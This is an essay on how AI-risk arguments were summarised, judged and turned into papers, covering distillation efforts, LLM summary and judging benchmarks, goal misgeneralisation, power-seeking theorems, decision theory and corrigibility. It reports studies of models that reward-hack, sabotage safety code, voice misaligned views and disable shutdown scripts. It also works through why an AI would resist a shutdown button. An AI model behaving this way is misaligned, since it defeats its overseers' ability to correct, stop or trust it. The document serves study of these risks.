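In April 2022 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, asked for people to specialise in this work. In *Call For Distillers*, he says many alignment researchers write badly, including himself. After working out the rough mathematics for one result, he took about two months to write it up, and he still didn't think the explanation was all that good.

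Wentworth describes two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller takes published research and explains its purpose, with new examples and the intuition behind the mathematics. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, was already doing something like this for a wider audience. An adjunct distiller works alongside a researcher and writes up their ideas as they develop, as Mark Xu had done for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. The adjunct can also speed up the research, because a good example sometimes helps a researcher see what they were missing.

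Within weeks, a student group at the University of California, Berkeley launched a distillation contest for university students. It drew 48 entries from 26 universities. Two people working in alignment scored each entry on criteria such as depth, clarity and length. First prize went to an explanation of one of Wentworth's own research programmes. The organiser and helpers spent about 140 hours on the contest, or roughly three hours per entry.

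The organiser judged the contest mostly by the people discovered through it. Several Berkeley entrants were new to the group, and people had started asking for the names of promising students. Wentworth thought the winner was at about the right level for a research training programme. These are good results for a talent search, but they are little evidence of whether the entries helped anyone understand the research. The organiser, who hadn't studied computer science, found the entries useful and had heard the same from a couple of other readers. The judges were specialists, who can check whether an explanation is correct but can't easily notice where a beginner gets lost.

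A six-week practicum followed in September. Participants were to form groups of three or four, decide what makes a distillation helpful, write one and review how it had gone. The organisers planned three to five groups, or at most about 20 people. In *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, they admit they aren't sure what makes a distillation great. One applicant thought the opening weeks had too much theory and suggested that everybody write something short in the first week, get feedback and rewrite it. That seems right, because writers need to find out what readers misunderstand.

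Neither project did much to help critics who wanted to read the case for ruin. Wentworth asked for explanations of technical research, and the student contest sent short arguments for the importance of AI safety to a separate competition. Most of the organised effort therefore went into helping people who already wanted to work on alignment.

### Why money and encouragement were not enough

In May 2022 another LessWrong user criticised the whole approach of encouraging or paying people to write, because it assumes that plenty of people already know how to explain things well and only need a reason to do it. The critic thought that basically nobody knows how, and that even the best explainers succeed only some of the time or with great effort. Bright school pupils write terrible mathematical proofs and terrible explanations. A university course reliably teaches them to write better proofs,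 but no comparable course exists for explanations, so the critic expected money and encouragement to produce mostly mediocre work.

Wentworth broadly agreed. He said his call had been worth posting because it took little effort to write, but that it hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. He still defended paying for explanations, since funders who can't write well can still find the few people who do. An explanation is public and short, and even a non-specialist can judge it. The main risk is that readers may wrongly believe they have understood, but funders can reduce this risk by making readers use what they have learned.

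Later evidence mostly supports the critic. A LessWrong user who reviewed Wentworth's post said that some distillations had been great but many felt "kinda meh", and that seeing the word "distillation" in a title had become off-putting. People often write distillations to teach themselves a subject, which is a sensible way to learn but fills a forum with explanations by people who have only just understood the material. The reviewer also noticed that the community had responded with individual distillations, although Wentworth had asked for people to become distillers. A contest can attract 48 essays without giving their writers a reason to continue.

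The critic's own proposal was to study explanation as a science. *Exposition as science*, a follow-up post, gives some concrete techniques. One is to model what readers believe at each point, including the misunderstanding they are most likely to have. Another is to give four kinds of example for each new concept, because textbooks usually stop at the obvious ones. For instrumental convergence, they could be:

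- **Obvious example:** an AI that people tell to make money tries to get more computers.
- **Surprising example:** an AI that people tell to fetch coffee resists being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.
- **Surprising non-example:** an AI wants to survive for its own sake. Survival is then one of its goals, while instrumental convergence is about means.
- **Obvious non-example:** a calculator adds two numbers.

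The surprising non-example is probably the most useful for critics. People who object that machines have no survival instinct have usually misread instrumental convergence as a claim about instincts, and this example corrects the misreading in two sentences. The post gives no evidence that readers learn more when given all four kinds of example, though this would be easy to test.

### What lasted

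The simplest way to shorten a body of writing is to select from it. LessWrong's team chose 49 essays as the *Highlights from the Sequences*. At the 2,000 to 3,000 words per post that RationalWiki assumed, they would take about seven to ten hours to read. Selection keeps the qualifications within each essay. But the *Highlights* are nearly all about how to reason, so a critic who reads them will still not know why Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone.

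One reader, Akash, published notes that shorten these essays further. He had lived for months among people who quote the Sequences, but still found plenty in the *Highlights* that he hadn't picked up from conversation. He wrote a few sentences on each essay, mostly to help himself remember them, and warned that his notes don't replace the originals. Many of the notes are good, but for an essay on twelve virtues of rationality he writes only that Yudkowsky describes twelve virtues, without naming any. He also says he doesn't think his summary of an essay on thermodynamics captures it well.

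One of Akash's notes changes the meaning of the essay it summarises. In his essay on evidence, Yudkowsky says, in effect, that an event is evidence about a question if it is more likely under some answers than under others. In Akash's version, something that could happen "in all possible worlds" is not evidence. For example, a medical test might be positive for 90 per cent of sick people and 10 per cent of healthy ones. Akash's wording would rule out a positive result as evidence, since healthy people sometimes test positive. By Yudkowsky's definition, the result is good evidence, because it multiplies the odds of illness by nine. A critic who had read only the note could accuse Yudkowsky of an obvious mistake he didn't make.

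Yudkowsky and a small team built Arbital in the mid-2010s to explain mathematics and alignment, with several versions of some pages for readers with different backgrounds. Readers of its guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, said what they already knew and were given a path to match. The team stopped work in 2017, and the site slowly decayed until LessWrong imported its pages in 2025. The Bayes guide may be the best distillation the community has produced. According to Akash, Yudkowsky now considers his older essay on the subject obsolete and sends readers to the guide. Authors rarely replace their originals this way, and a newcomer whose friends recommend both the summary and the original saves no time.

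AISafety.info, which Rob Miles started, has hundreds of short answers to questions such as why people couldn't simply switch off a dangerous AI. Critics can go directly to the step they doubt, but the format makes it harder to see how the steps fit together. A critic might accept ten answers and still not know whether the conclusion depends on all of them or only one.

Courses have perhaps done the most to give newcomers a common starting point. By 2022, AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course designed by the researcher Richard Ngo, was standard enough that the practicum looked for applicants who had finished it or had equivalent knowledge. BlueDot Impact took over the course and revised the readings as the field changed. Teaching is easier than writing because a facilitator can hear where a group is confused and correct it immediately, while a writer has to anticipate the confusion. But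 every new group needs another person who understands the material. Most people who sign up are also already interested, so a course does little for sceptics with only an hour to spare.

Most of these products serve people who have decided to learn more. A critic still deciding whether to read at all needs a few pages that give the argument, its main qualifications, and references to the defence of each step. Bensinger's five premises came close to this.

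### Machine summaries

A language model can now summarise a million words in minutes, which might replace the effort that exhausted Distill's volunteers, but the summary may leave out important qualifications. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the originals, such as "the treatment is effective" where the researchers had said only that it was effective in the patients they studied. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries as in human ones. Asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem, and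 newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Those models are now well out of date, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the leading models of late 2026. This kind of error is still worth checking for, because it does the most damage to the ruin argument. For example, a summary that drops the words "strong default" from Bensinger's premises turns them into unqualified predictions, which a critic can refute with a single exception.

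Readers can check a machine summary without reading the whole original. Suppose the summary makes 300 claims and cites the passage that supports each one. A reader who picks 30 claims at random and spends two minutes on each will need an hour. If all 30 are right, the reader can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one claim in ten is wrong. This doesn't reveal omissions, so the reader should also open the original at a few random places and see whether the summary covers what is there. The checking takes an hour or two, compared with 67 hours to read the original, and a critic who has done it can honestly say how they know what the argument is.

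### Software as a judge

Some people may want a model to judge an argument as well as shorten it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the closest test of this in alignment. A model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them on a five-point scale. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion agreed with the preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

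The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on about 55 of 92 pairs (60 per cent), when guessing would get 46. The other models included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at the time on general tests of agentic work. Their scores were all too close to chance to distinguish from guessing, and the lowest was about 41 per cent.

One cause of the errors was that the models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. They were given the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to do this. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall score, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability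 by up to 25 percentage points.

The comparison somewhat favours the humans. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter pointed out that the researchers had discussed the proposals with each other and the models hadn't. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, which is also close to chance. A co-author accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Their agreement also doesn't prove that they were right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

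An earlier project, *TastyBench*, avoided relying on opinion by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gain citations. The models did badly at this too, but its creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could separate sound research proposals from weak ones. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4 per cent of the weak ones. When instructed to be aggressive, it caught 55.6 per cent of the weak ones but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. A critic of the canon could similarly get rejections by asking for a harsh review, and a defender could get approval by asking politely. Asking the same model many times wouldn't fix this, because its copies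 share the same biases.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of the reasoning used in philosophy and AI futurism, where experiments give little feedback. This kind of reasoning resembles the canon more than research proposals do. But somebody still has to decide which answers count as good, and qualified people disagree on this subject. A critic would do better to ask a model which passage defends the step they doubt, since they can read that passage and judge it themselves.

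## What changed when forum arguments became papers

Distillers try to preserve an argument's conclusion, but researchers who turn the argument into a paper often have to change it, because a theorem needs exact definitions and an experiment needs something to measure. Researchers have turned four ideas from the canon into papers. These ideas concern the goals that trained systems acquire, the means that different goals have in common, how a rational agent decides, and whether an AI would accept correction.

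### Learned goals and a coin at the end of the level

By 2016 Yudkowsky and Christiano were publicly discussing the worry that a system trained for one goal might end up pursuing another. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues turned this worry into a theory in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They also posted the paper in instalments on the Alignment Forum, a technical site linked to LessWrong.

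"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Gradient descent is one, since it searches for network settings that do well in training. It might settle on a network that itself searches through plans, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. Nobody chooses that network's objective directly, and the objective only has to produce good results during training.

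Their toy example is a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either goal. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the program may head for the furniture. They also make the comparison with evolution that Erhardt later used, but only as an analogy. They are particularly concerned about a system that understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to something else.

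The theory is about what happens inside a network, which was very hard to observe in 2019. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) made it testable by looking only at behaviour. Under its definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if, in a new setting, it still acts capably but appears to pursue something else, and so earns little reward. An agent that gets stuck has failed in a different and usually less dangerous way.

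Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end. The researchers then moved it to random places the agent could reach. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

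Instead of "run right", the agent might have learned to seek the wall next to the coin, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. But the system's "critic", the component that estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of one small network had therefore learned two different wrong goals. This fits poorly with the 2019 theory, which describes a mesa-optimiser as having an objective that its search uses, because a system may reliably go to the wrong place without having a single objective of that kind.

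The failure was also fairly easy to fix. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication at DeepMind in which training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of a level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with another method learned to pursue moved coins without any reward information in the new levels.

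Critics can thus respond to the experiment, as they couldn't to the theory, by saying that developers should vary the training situations. Defenders can reply that the researchers knew which detail to vary. In another experiment, an agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, 89 per cent of the time in one set of 102 tests. The reward hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, and a developer might not think to ask. The detail that worries Yudkowsky most is whether the AI could get away with taking control, and developers can't safely include real opportunities to do so in training.

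This reply goes well beyond what the experiment measured. Langosco and colleagues say that they do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that goals can misgeneralise without it. They offer a formal test for goal-directed behaviour, which estimates whether an agent's path is more likely if it was pursuing a goal or if it was following a rule without one. The test worked in a small grid, giving a 99.99 per cent probability of goal pursuit to an agent that went to the goal's old position and about 7 per cent to one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable for large systems.

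### Misaligned language models in 2025

Better evidence has since come from language models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it selected open-ended questions unrelated to code. About a fifth of its answers were misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write it.

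In November 2025 a team at Anthropic that included Hubinger reported a similar result from more realistic training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training where they knew it could cheat. As it learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model continued to cheat.

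These results are closer to the original worry than CoinRun is, because the behaviour spread to unrelated situations and included deceiving people. However, the Anthropic team's tasks rewarded cheating by mistake, and Betley's team deliberately trained the model on bad examples, whereas the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. According to the 2019 theory, the same could happen in a system powerful enough to be dangerous, but nobody has shown that yet. The language-model results also don't show whether the models search for plans that serve a lasting objective or imitate a bad character when something in the conversation suggests one. Imitation would still be dangerous, but a developer would try to prevent it differently. The fact that changing a single instruction worked fits imitation rather well.

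### A theorem about most goals

Instrumental convergence was a prose argument long before anyone proved anything about it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended it to any means that would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Critics such as Yann LeCun replied that the argument attributes human instincts to machines.

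Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to settle this with mathematics. A small example gives the main idea. A robot can go left and be off for ever, or go right into a corridor that leads to rooms A and B, and stay in either room. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only the place where it ends up matters. Take any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, and give one to each of the three end points. There are six ways to do this:

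| Off | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. In any case where being off is best, swapping its reward with room A's makes room A best, so the robot should go right. Each case that favours left is therefore paired with one that favours right, and the cases in which room B is best also favour right. With 999 rooms, being off would be best in only one case in a thousand.

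The general theorem uses the same swap. If the long-run outcomes available in one direction include a copy of those available in the other, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first direction as the second. The researchers also define power, roughly as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If each end point's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot can expect 1/2 if it is off and 2/3 in the corridor, where it can choose the higher of two such numbers. Going right therefore gives the robot more power and is also the better choice for most goals.

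The theorem also applies to Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score. The proof doesn't rely on a fear of death, so it answers the charge of attributing human instincts to machines.

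The theorem is narrower than Bostrom's claim, though. It applies to perfectly optimal behaviour in a world that has finitely many states and that the agent can observe completely. Real AI systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe everything. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent that keeps its options open must take options from people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when it would, and they conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense.

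A critic can also ask what "most" means, as with Erhardt's utility functions. The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. In the table, room A is best in only two of the six cases, as often as being off. By the same count, the robot will "tend" not to settle in room A, but that doesn't mean people can't build a robot that does. Whether they can build one that accepts being switched off depends on how training selects goals, which the theorem doesn't cover. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but point out that this may be hard.

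### Turner's doubts and the philosophers' objections

Alex Turner, the lead author, had reservations early on. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from a powerful AI. The next year he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many agents that aren't optimal, including ones that accept the first good-enough plan or pick the best of a few random ones. The extended results mainly require that changing an agent's goal can redirect what it does, so they apply to far more realistic systems. Turner considered them the better basis for explaining the danger to other researchers.

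But he had also come to think that the first paper made a serious mistake by treating reward as what a trained agent tries to get. Reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and what the network ends up pursuing is a separate question. He added warnings about this to the paper. He still thought the theorems were informative about agents that choose by outcomes, but feared that publicising them would encourage a misguided picture of AI as maximising a utility function. By September 2024 he was no longer very gloomy about technical alignment and worried more about people misusing AI.

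CoinRun illustrates the mistake. The agent received points for coins but learned to run right, so a theorem about the best way to collect coins wouldn't have predicted its behaviour. Defenders of the ruin argument often rely on both results, but CoinRun shows that training may fail to instil the reward as a goal, while the theorem describes agents that pursue their reward perfectly. The two are compatible if the theorem is applied to whatever goal the system has learned. "Most" then has to refer to the goals that training is likely to produce, and nobody knows how those are distributed.

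Philosophers have made similar points. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad reviews several theorems of this kind, including Turner's, and thinks they don't adequately support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. J. Dmitri Gallow instead gave an agent randomly chosen desires and worked out which choices would be rational. He found biases towards keeping its present desires, leaving less to chance, and having more choices later. He didn't find a general bias towards acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

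I think the theorem is still an advance for both sides. Before it, people often argued about whether a machine could "want" to survive. Now critics can accept that survival is useful for most conceivable goals but deny that most conceivable goals are the relevant ones. Most of the remaining disagreement is about training, where experiments can help.

### A decision theory that took a mini-book

Yudkowsky's decision theory stayed informal for longer. It grew out of Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. You may take the opaque box or both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

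Causal decision theory, the most popular account among philosophers, recommends taking both boxes. The predictor has already filled them, so taking both gets you 1,000 dollars more whatever they contain. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. But it has odd implications in other cases. Suppose a brain lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, even though giving up wouldn't remove it.

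Yudkowsky thought he could get both cases right, but for a long time he didn't publish a full account. Wei Dai, who also wrote on LessWrong, saw little hope of one appearing soon and proposed an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky responded with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a short list of starting ideas from which a reader with enough background could recreate the theory. He said a real explanation would take a "mini-book".

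In the 111-page *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky claims that his theory handles Newcomb's problem and cases like the lesion problem, and that it produces cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. He also claims that, across a large class of problems, followers of the two standard decision theories would choose to imitate his if they could. But he doesn't present the decision procedure until page 98, and even there he postpones the formal statement. One LessWrong reader gave up after about 25 pages, skipped ahead in search of an equation and didn't find one. Another answered that prose is essential for such material. Both were right, since the prose explained why somebody might want such a theory but gave a critic little to check.

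*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) argued that researchers would need a better decision theory to align machines smarter than humans. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) made the case for one to philosophers. Its rule is to treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If someone has predicted your choice, they have in effect worked out what your function does, so the function's output affects both your choice and the prediction.

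If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent whose decision function outputs "one box" gets 990,000 dollars on average. An agent whose function outputs "both" averages 11,000 dollars, from the certain 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of the million. Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. It also permits smoking in the lesion case, because the lesion was there from birth and doesn't depend on what the function outputs.

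The idea was recognisably the same as in 2010, but the theory now had a rule that others could apply to new cases. The workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) said that both standard theories face "fatal counterexamples". The version published in a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), no longer called the counterexamples fatal. The weaker wording is fairer, because many philosophers don't accept that these cases count against the standard theories.

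### Schwarz's referee report

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already gone through one round. Schwarz then published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory struggles in academic philosophy. He separated his reasons for thinking the theory wrong from his reasons for thinking the paper unready, and said that published papers rarely convince him either.

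Schwarz's best-known objection is about blackmail. Suppose a secret would ruin you, and somebody demands one dollar to keep it. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and no choice you make now will change that. He admits that he can't prove this from premises both sides share.

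Many replies on LessWrong said the case can't arise, because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly and targets only people who will pay would never threaten anyone who refuses. But Schwarz had specified a blackmailer who is sometimes wrong, though extremely reliable. A commenter in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that the 2017 paper itself says an agent should still refuse when the prediction is imperfect.

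How accurate the blackmailer's predictions must be for refusal to be better depends on the sums involved. Say the demand is one dollar, ruin would cost you a million dollars, and the blackmailer has probability e of wrongly predicting what you will do. If you would refuse, you lose e × 1,000,000 dollars on average. If you would pay, you lose (1 − e) × 1 dollar on average. Refusing is better only if e is below about one in a million. If the demand were 100,000 dollars, refusing would be better at error rates up to about 9 per cent. Under functional decision theory, you would therefore pay the one dollar to almost any real blackmailer. The example still shows where the two sides disagree, but the theory's advice is less reckless than it sounds.

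In another reply, a LessWrong user asked how you know that you are the real person being blackmailed. You might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction of what you would do, in which case refusing protects the real you. Someone else in the thread objected that the paper never states this assumption, so it is unfair to blame philosophers for missing it. They added that causal decision theory can also recommend refusing if you might be a simulation, since your refusal would then cause the blackmailer to leave the real person alone. Supporters of the paper's theory were filling in its premises after publication, much as readers of the canon often have to.

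Schwarz also questions Yudkowsky and Soares's repeated claim that followers of the theory do better. Once the demand has arrived, people who pay do better than people who refuse, though people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime. He adds that an engineer could get the same benefit by building a causal decision-maker that is vengeful or cares about others. Supporters answer that this changes the problem, because the agent now wants different things.

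The most technical objection concerns impossible suppositions. What a given function outputs is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if it output something else is like asking what would happen if 7 were even. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition of that kind. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, quotes admissions in both the 2017 and 2020 papers that they lack a full account of such suppositions. He proposes a solution for humans. Because they don't know exactly which function describes them, they can ask what would happen if a different one did, which is possible. This may not work for an AI that can read its own source code, though Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable there too. He doesn't support functional decision theory himself, and would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

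The theory is therefore least finished for the machines that Soares and Fallenstein wanted it for. Publication did help critics, though. Nobody could have written a numbered report like Schwarz's about the list of ingredients. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, noted that academic decision theorists had said little about the theory in public, and he could aim his own criticism at one definite text.

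### Corrigibility, from a button to a fantasy novel

Most of these ideas became more formal over time, but corrigibility began in a research paper, and Yudkowsky later wrote his fullest statement of it as fiction.

In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong published *Corrigibility*, which deals with the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists the requirements from *Corrigibility*. The system should shut down when somebody presses the button and work normally otherwise. It should neither prevent nor cause a press, and it shouldn't build other systems that do either on its behalf.

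A numerical example shows why it is hard to make an AI accept being shut down. Suppose an AI expects 10 units of value from finishing its task and 4 from shutting down. It would give up as much as 6 units to stop people pressing the shutdown button. The designers could add a bonus of 6 for shutting down, so that it has no preference. With a bonus of 7 it would try to get the button pressed, and with 5 it would still resist. Even if they get the bonus exactly right, the AI has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the button reduces its expected value by a hundredth of a unit, the AI will let it break.

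The 2015 paper ended without a solution that met every requirement. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the field as having reached "something of an impasse". It considers giving the AI a strict duty to accept shutdown, but warns that the AI would then have a motive to look for loopholes. Still, a critic could see exactly what the problem was and try to solve it.

In 2022 Yudkowsky included a much broader account in *Planecrash*, as a list of more than a dozen design principles. They would make an AI suited to one limited job and keep it from thinking about much else. For example, it should seek a satisfactory solution rather than the best one, avoid large side effects, plan only a short time ahead, refrain from modelling other minds, and have humans approve its important steps. Accepting shutdown is only one item. The list is closer to how a cautious engineer might build a dangerous machine,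 but it is harder to criticise. Critics have to know it exists, most of its items have no exact definition, and readers can't tell which are essential or whether they would work together.

A few people have tried to discuss the same subject in ordinary prose. Shortly before the list appeared, Yudkowsky challenged LessWrong's readers to write their own, and several did. In 2024 Max Harms of MIRI argued in a series of posts that such lists describe the effects of one fairly simple property, a steady aim of keeping certain people able to correct the AI. In his view, developers should train for that property alone and treat items like Yudkowsky's as predictions about how the resulting system would behave. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) builds on those posts. It proposes written rules devoted only to corrigibility, attacks designed to provoke disobedience, and a formal measure of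 corrigibility that developers could use as a reward. These proposals would make Harms's idea testable, but most of Yudkowsky's items would still have no test of their own.

Other researchers have developed single items from Yudkowsky's list. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The AI scores each action by the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent any change to its goals without giving up any reward. Since the score already assumes this, actually resisting change can't improve it. The AI must also care only about the score of its next action, which is one form of the short planning horizon on the list. Hudson proves several properties of such goals and finds that they produce corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and when described in a language model's prompt. However, following a described goal is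 easier than acquiring it through training, so the prompting result is weak evidence about whether a powerful system would keep it.

Researchers have also tested how ordinary language models respond to shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would soon shut the computer down. In 79 of 100 runs the model disabled the script. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in 7 of 100. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that this happened because the instructions didn't make clear which one took priority. They repeated the test with a sentence saying that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models and found that some, including Grok 4, still interfered with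 the shutdown.

The dispute took months and advanced with each round, because anyone who doubted the result could change a sentence and run the test again. But the dispute was about whether today's models follow an instruction to stop, while the question in the 2015 paper was how to build an agent that understands it could gain by resisting and still doesn't. A model that obeys a clear instruction may not have worked out that it could gain by resisting.

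### Narrower claims with clearer answers

Judging by these four ideas, a paper usually tests a narrower argument than the original. The functional decision theory papers are the main exception because they defend nearly the same view as the 2010 manuscript, but the case for AI ruin hardly depends on that theory. For the ideas it does depend on, the papers replaced a powerful AI that has learned its goals in training with something easier to study, such as a video-game agent, a perfect maximiser or a button.

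Refuting one of these papers therefore doesn't refute the original argument. For example, moving the coin in a few training levels doesn't show that developers could prevent every dangerous goal. For the same reason, defenders can't cite the papers as proof of the original argument. To argue from CoinRun to human extinction, they need a further premise about how far the result extends to much more capable systems, and none of the papers establishes it.

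The papers do make that premise easier to find. Langosco and colleagues say they haven't shown mesa-optimisation, and Turner and colleagues say their results cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments. A critic can read those caveats in an hour and ask defenders for their best argument for going beyond the results.

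## How researchers and the public received the short versions

A paper on one idea from the canon doesn't explain how the whole case fits together. Most people hear that case in an essay, a talk or an interview, and a few alignment supporters have tried to find out how well these introductions work.

### What 28 researchers liked

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns report a pilot survey of about 28 people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. They chose authors at random from the 2021 conferences and asked them to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety, about three and a half hours of material. Participants scored each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table ranks the introductions on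 each question, with equals signs for ties.

| Introduction | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, blog posts on how AI changes as it grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on what AI researchers think | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, essay for language researchers | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| John Schulman, common arguments about alignment | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Stuart Russell, short essay | 3= | 2= | 4= |
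| Paul Christiano, talk on current research | 6= | not ranked | 4= |
| Ajeya Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Steinhardt's posts had the highest average score for liking, 5.7, followed by Gates's talk at 5.4, but the order of the two is uncertain. A commenter calculated that a gap that large would appear about 29 per cent of the time even if researchers liked both equally. The calculation treated the scores as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both, so comparing each person's two scores would be a better test.

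The pieces at the bottom of the table, by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, are ones that alignment supporters tend to recommend. Carlsmith had also set out his case premise by premise, which is what Chalmers wanted from the defenders of the ruin argument. A format that suits a philosopher may therefore put off a machine-learning researcher. The researchers repeatedly complained that the material was too philosophical, too speculative and too focused on fears about extinction. They wanted to see empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical introductions by machine-learning researchers for their colleagues.

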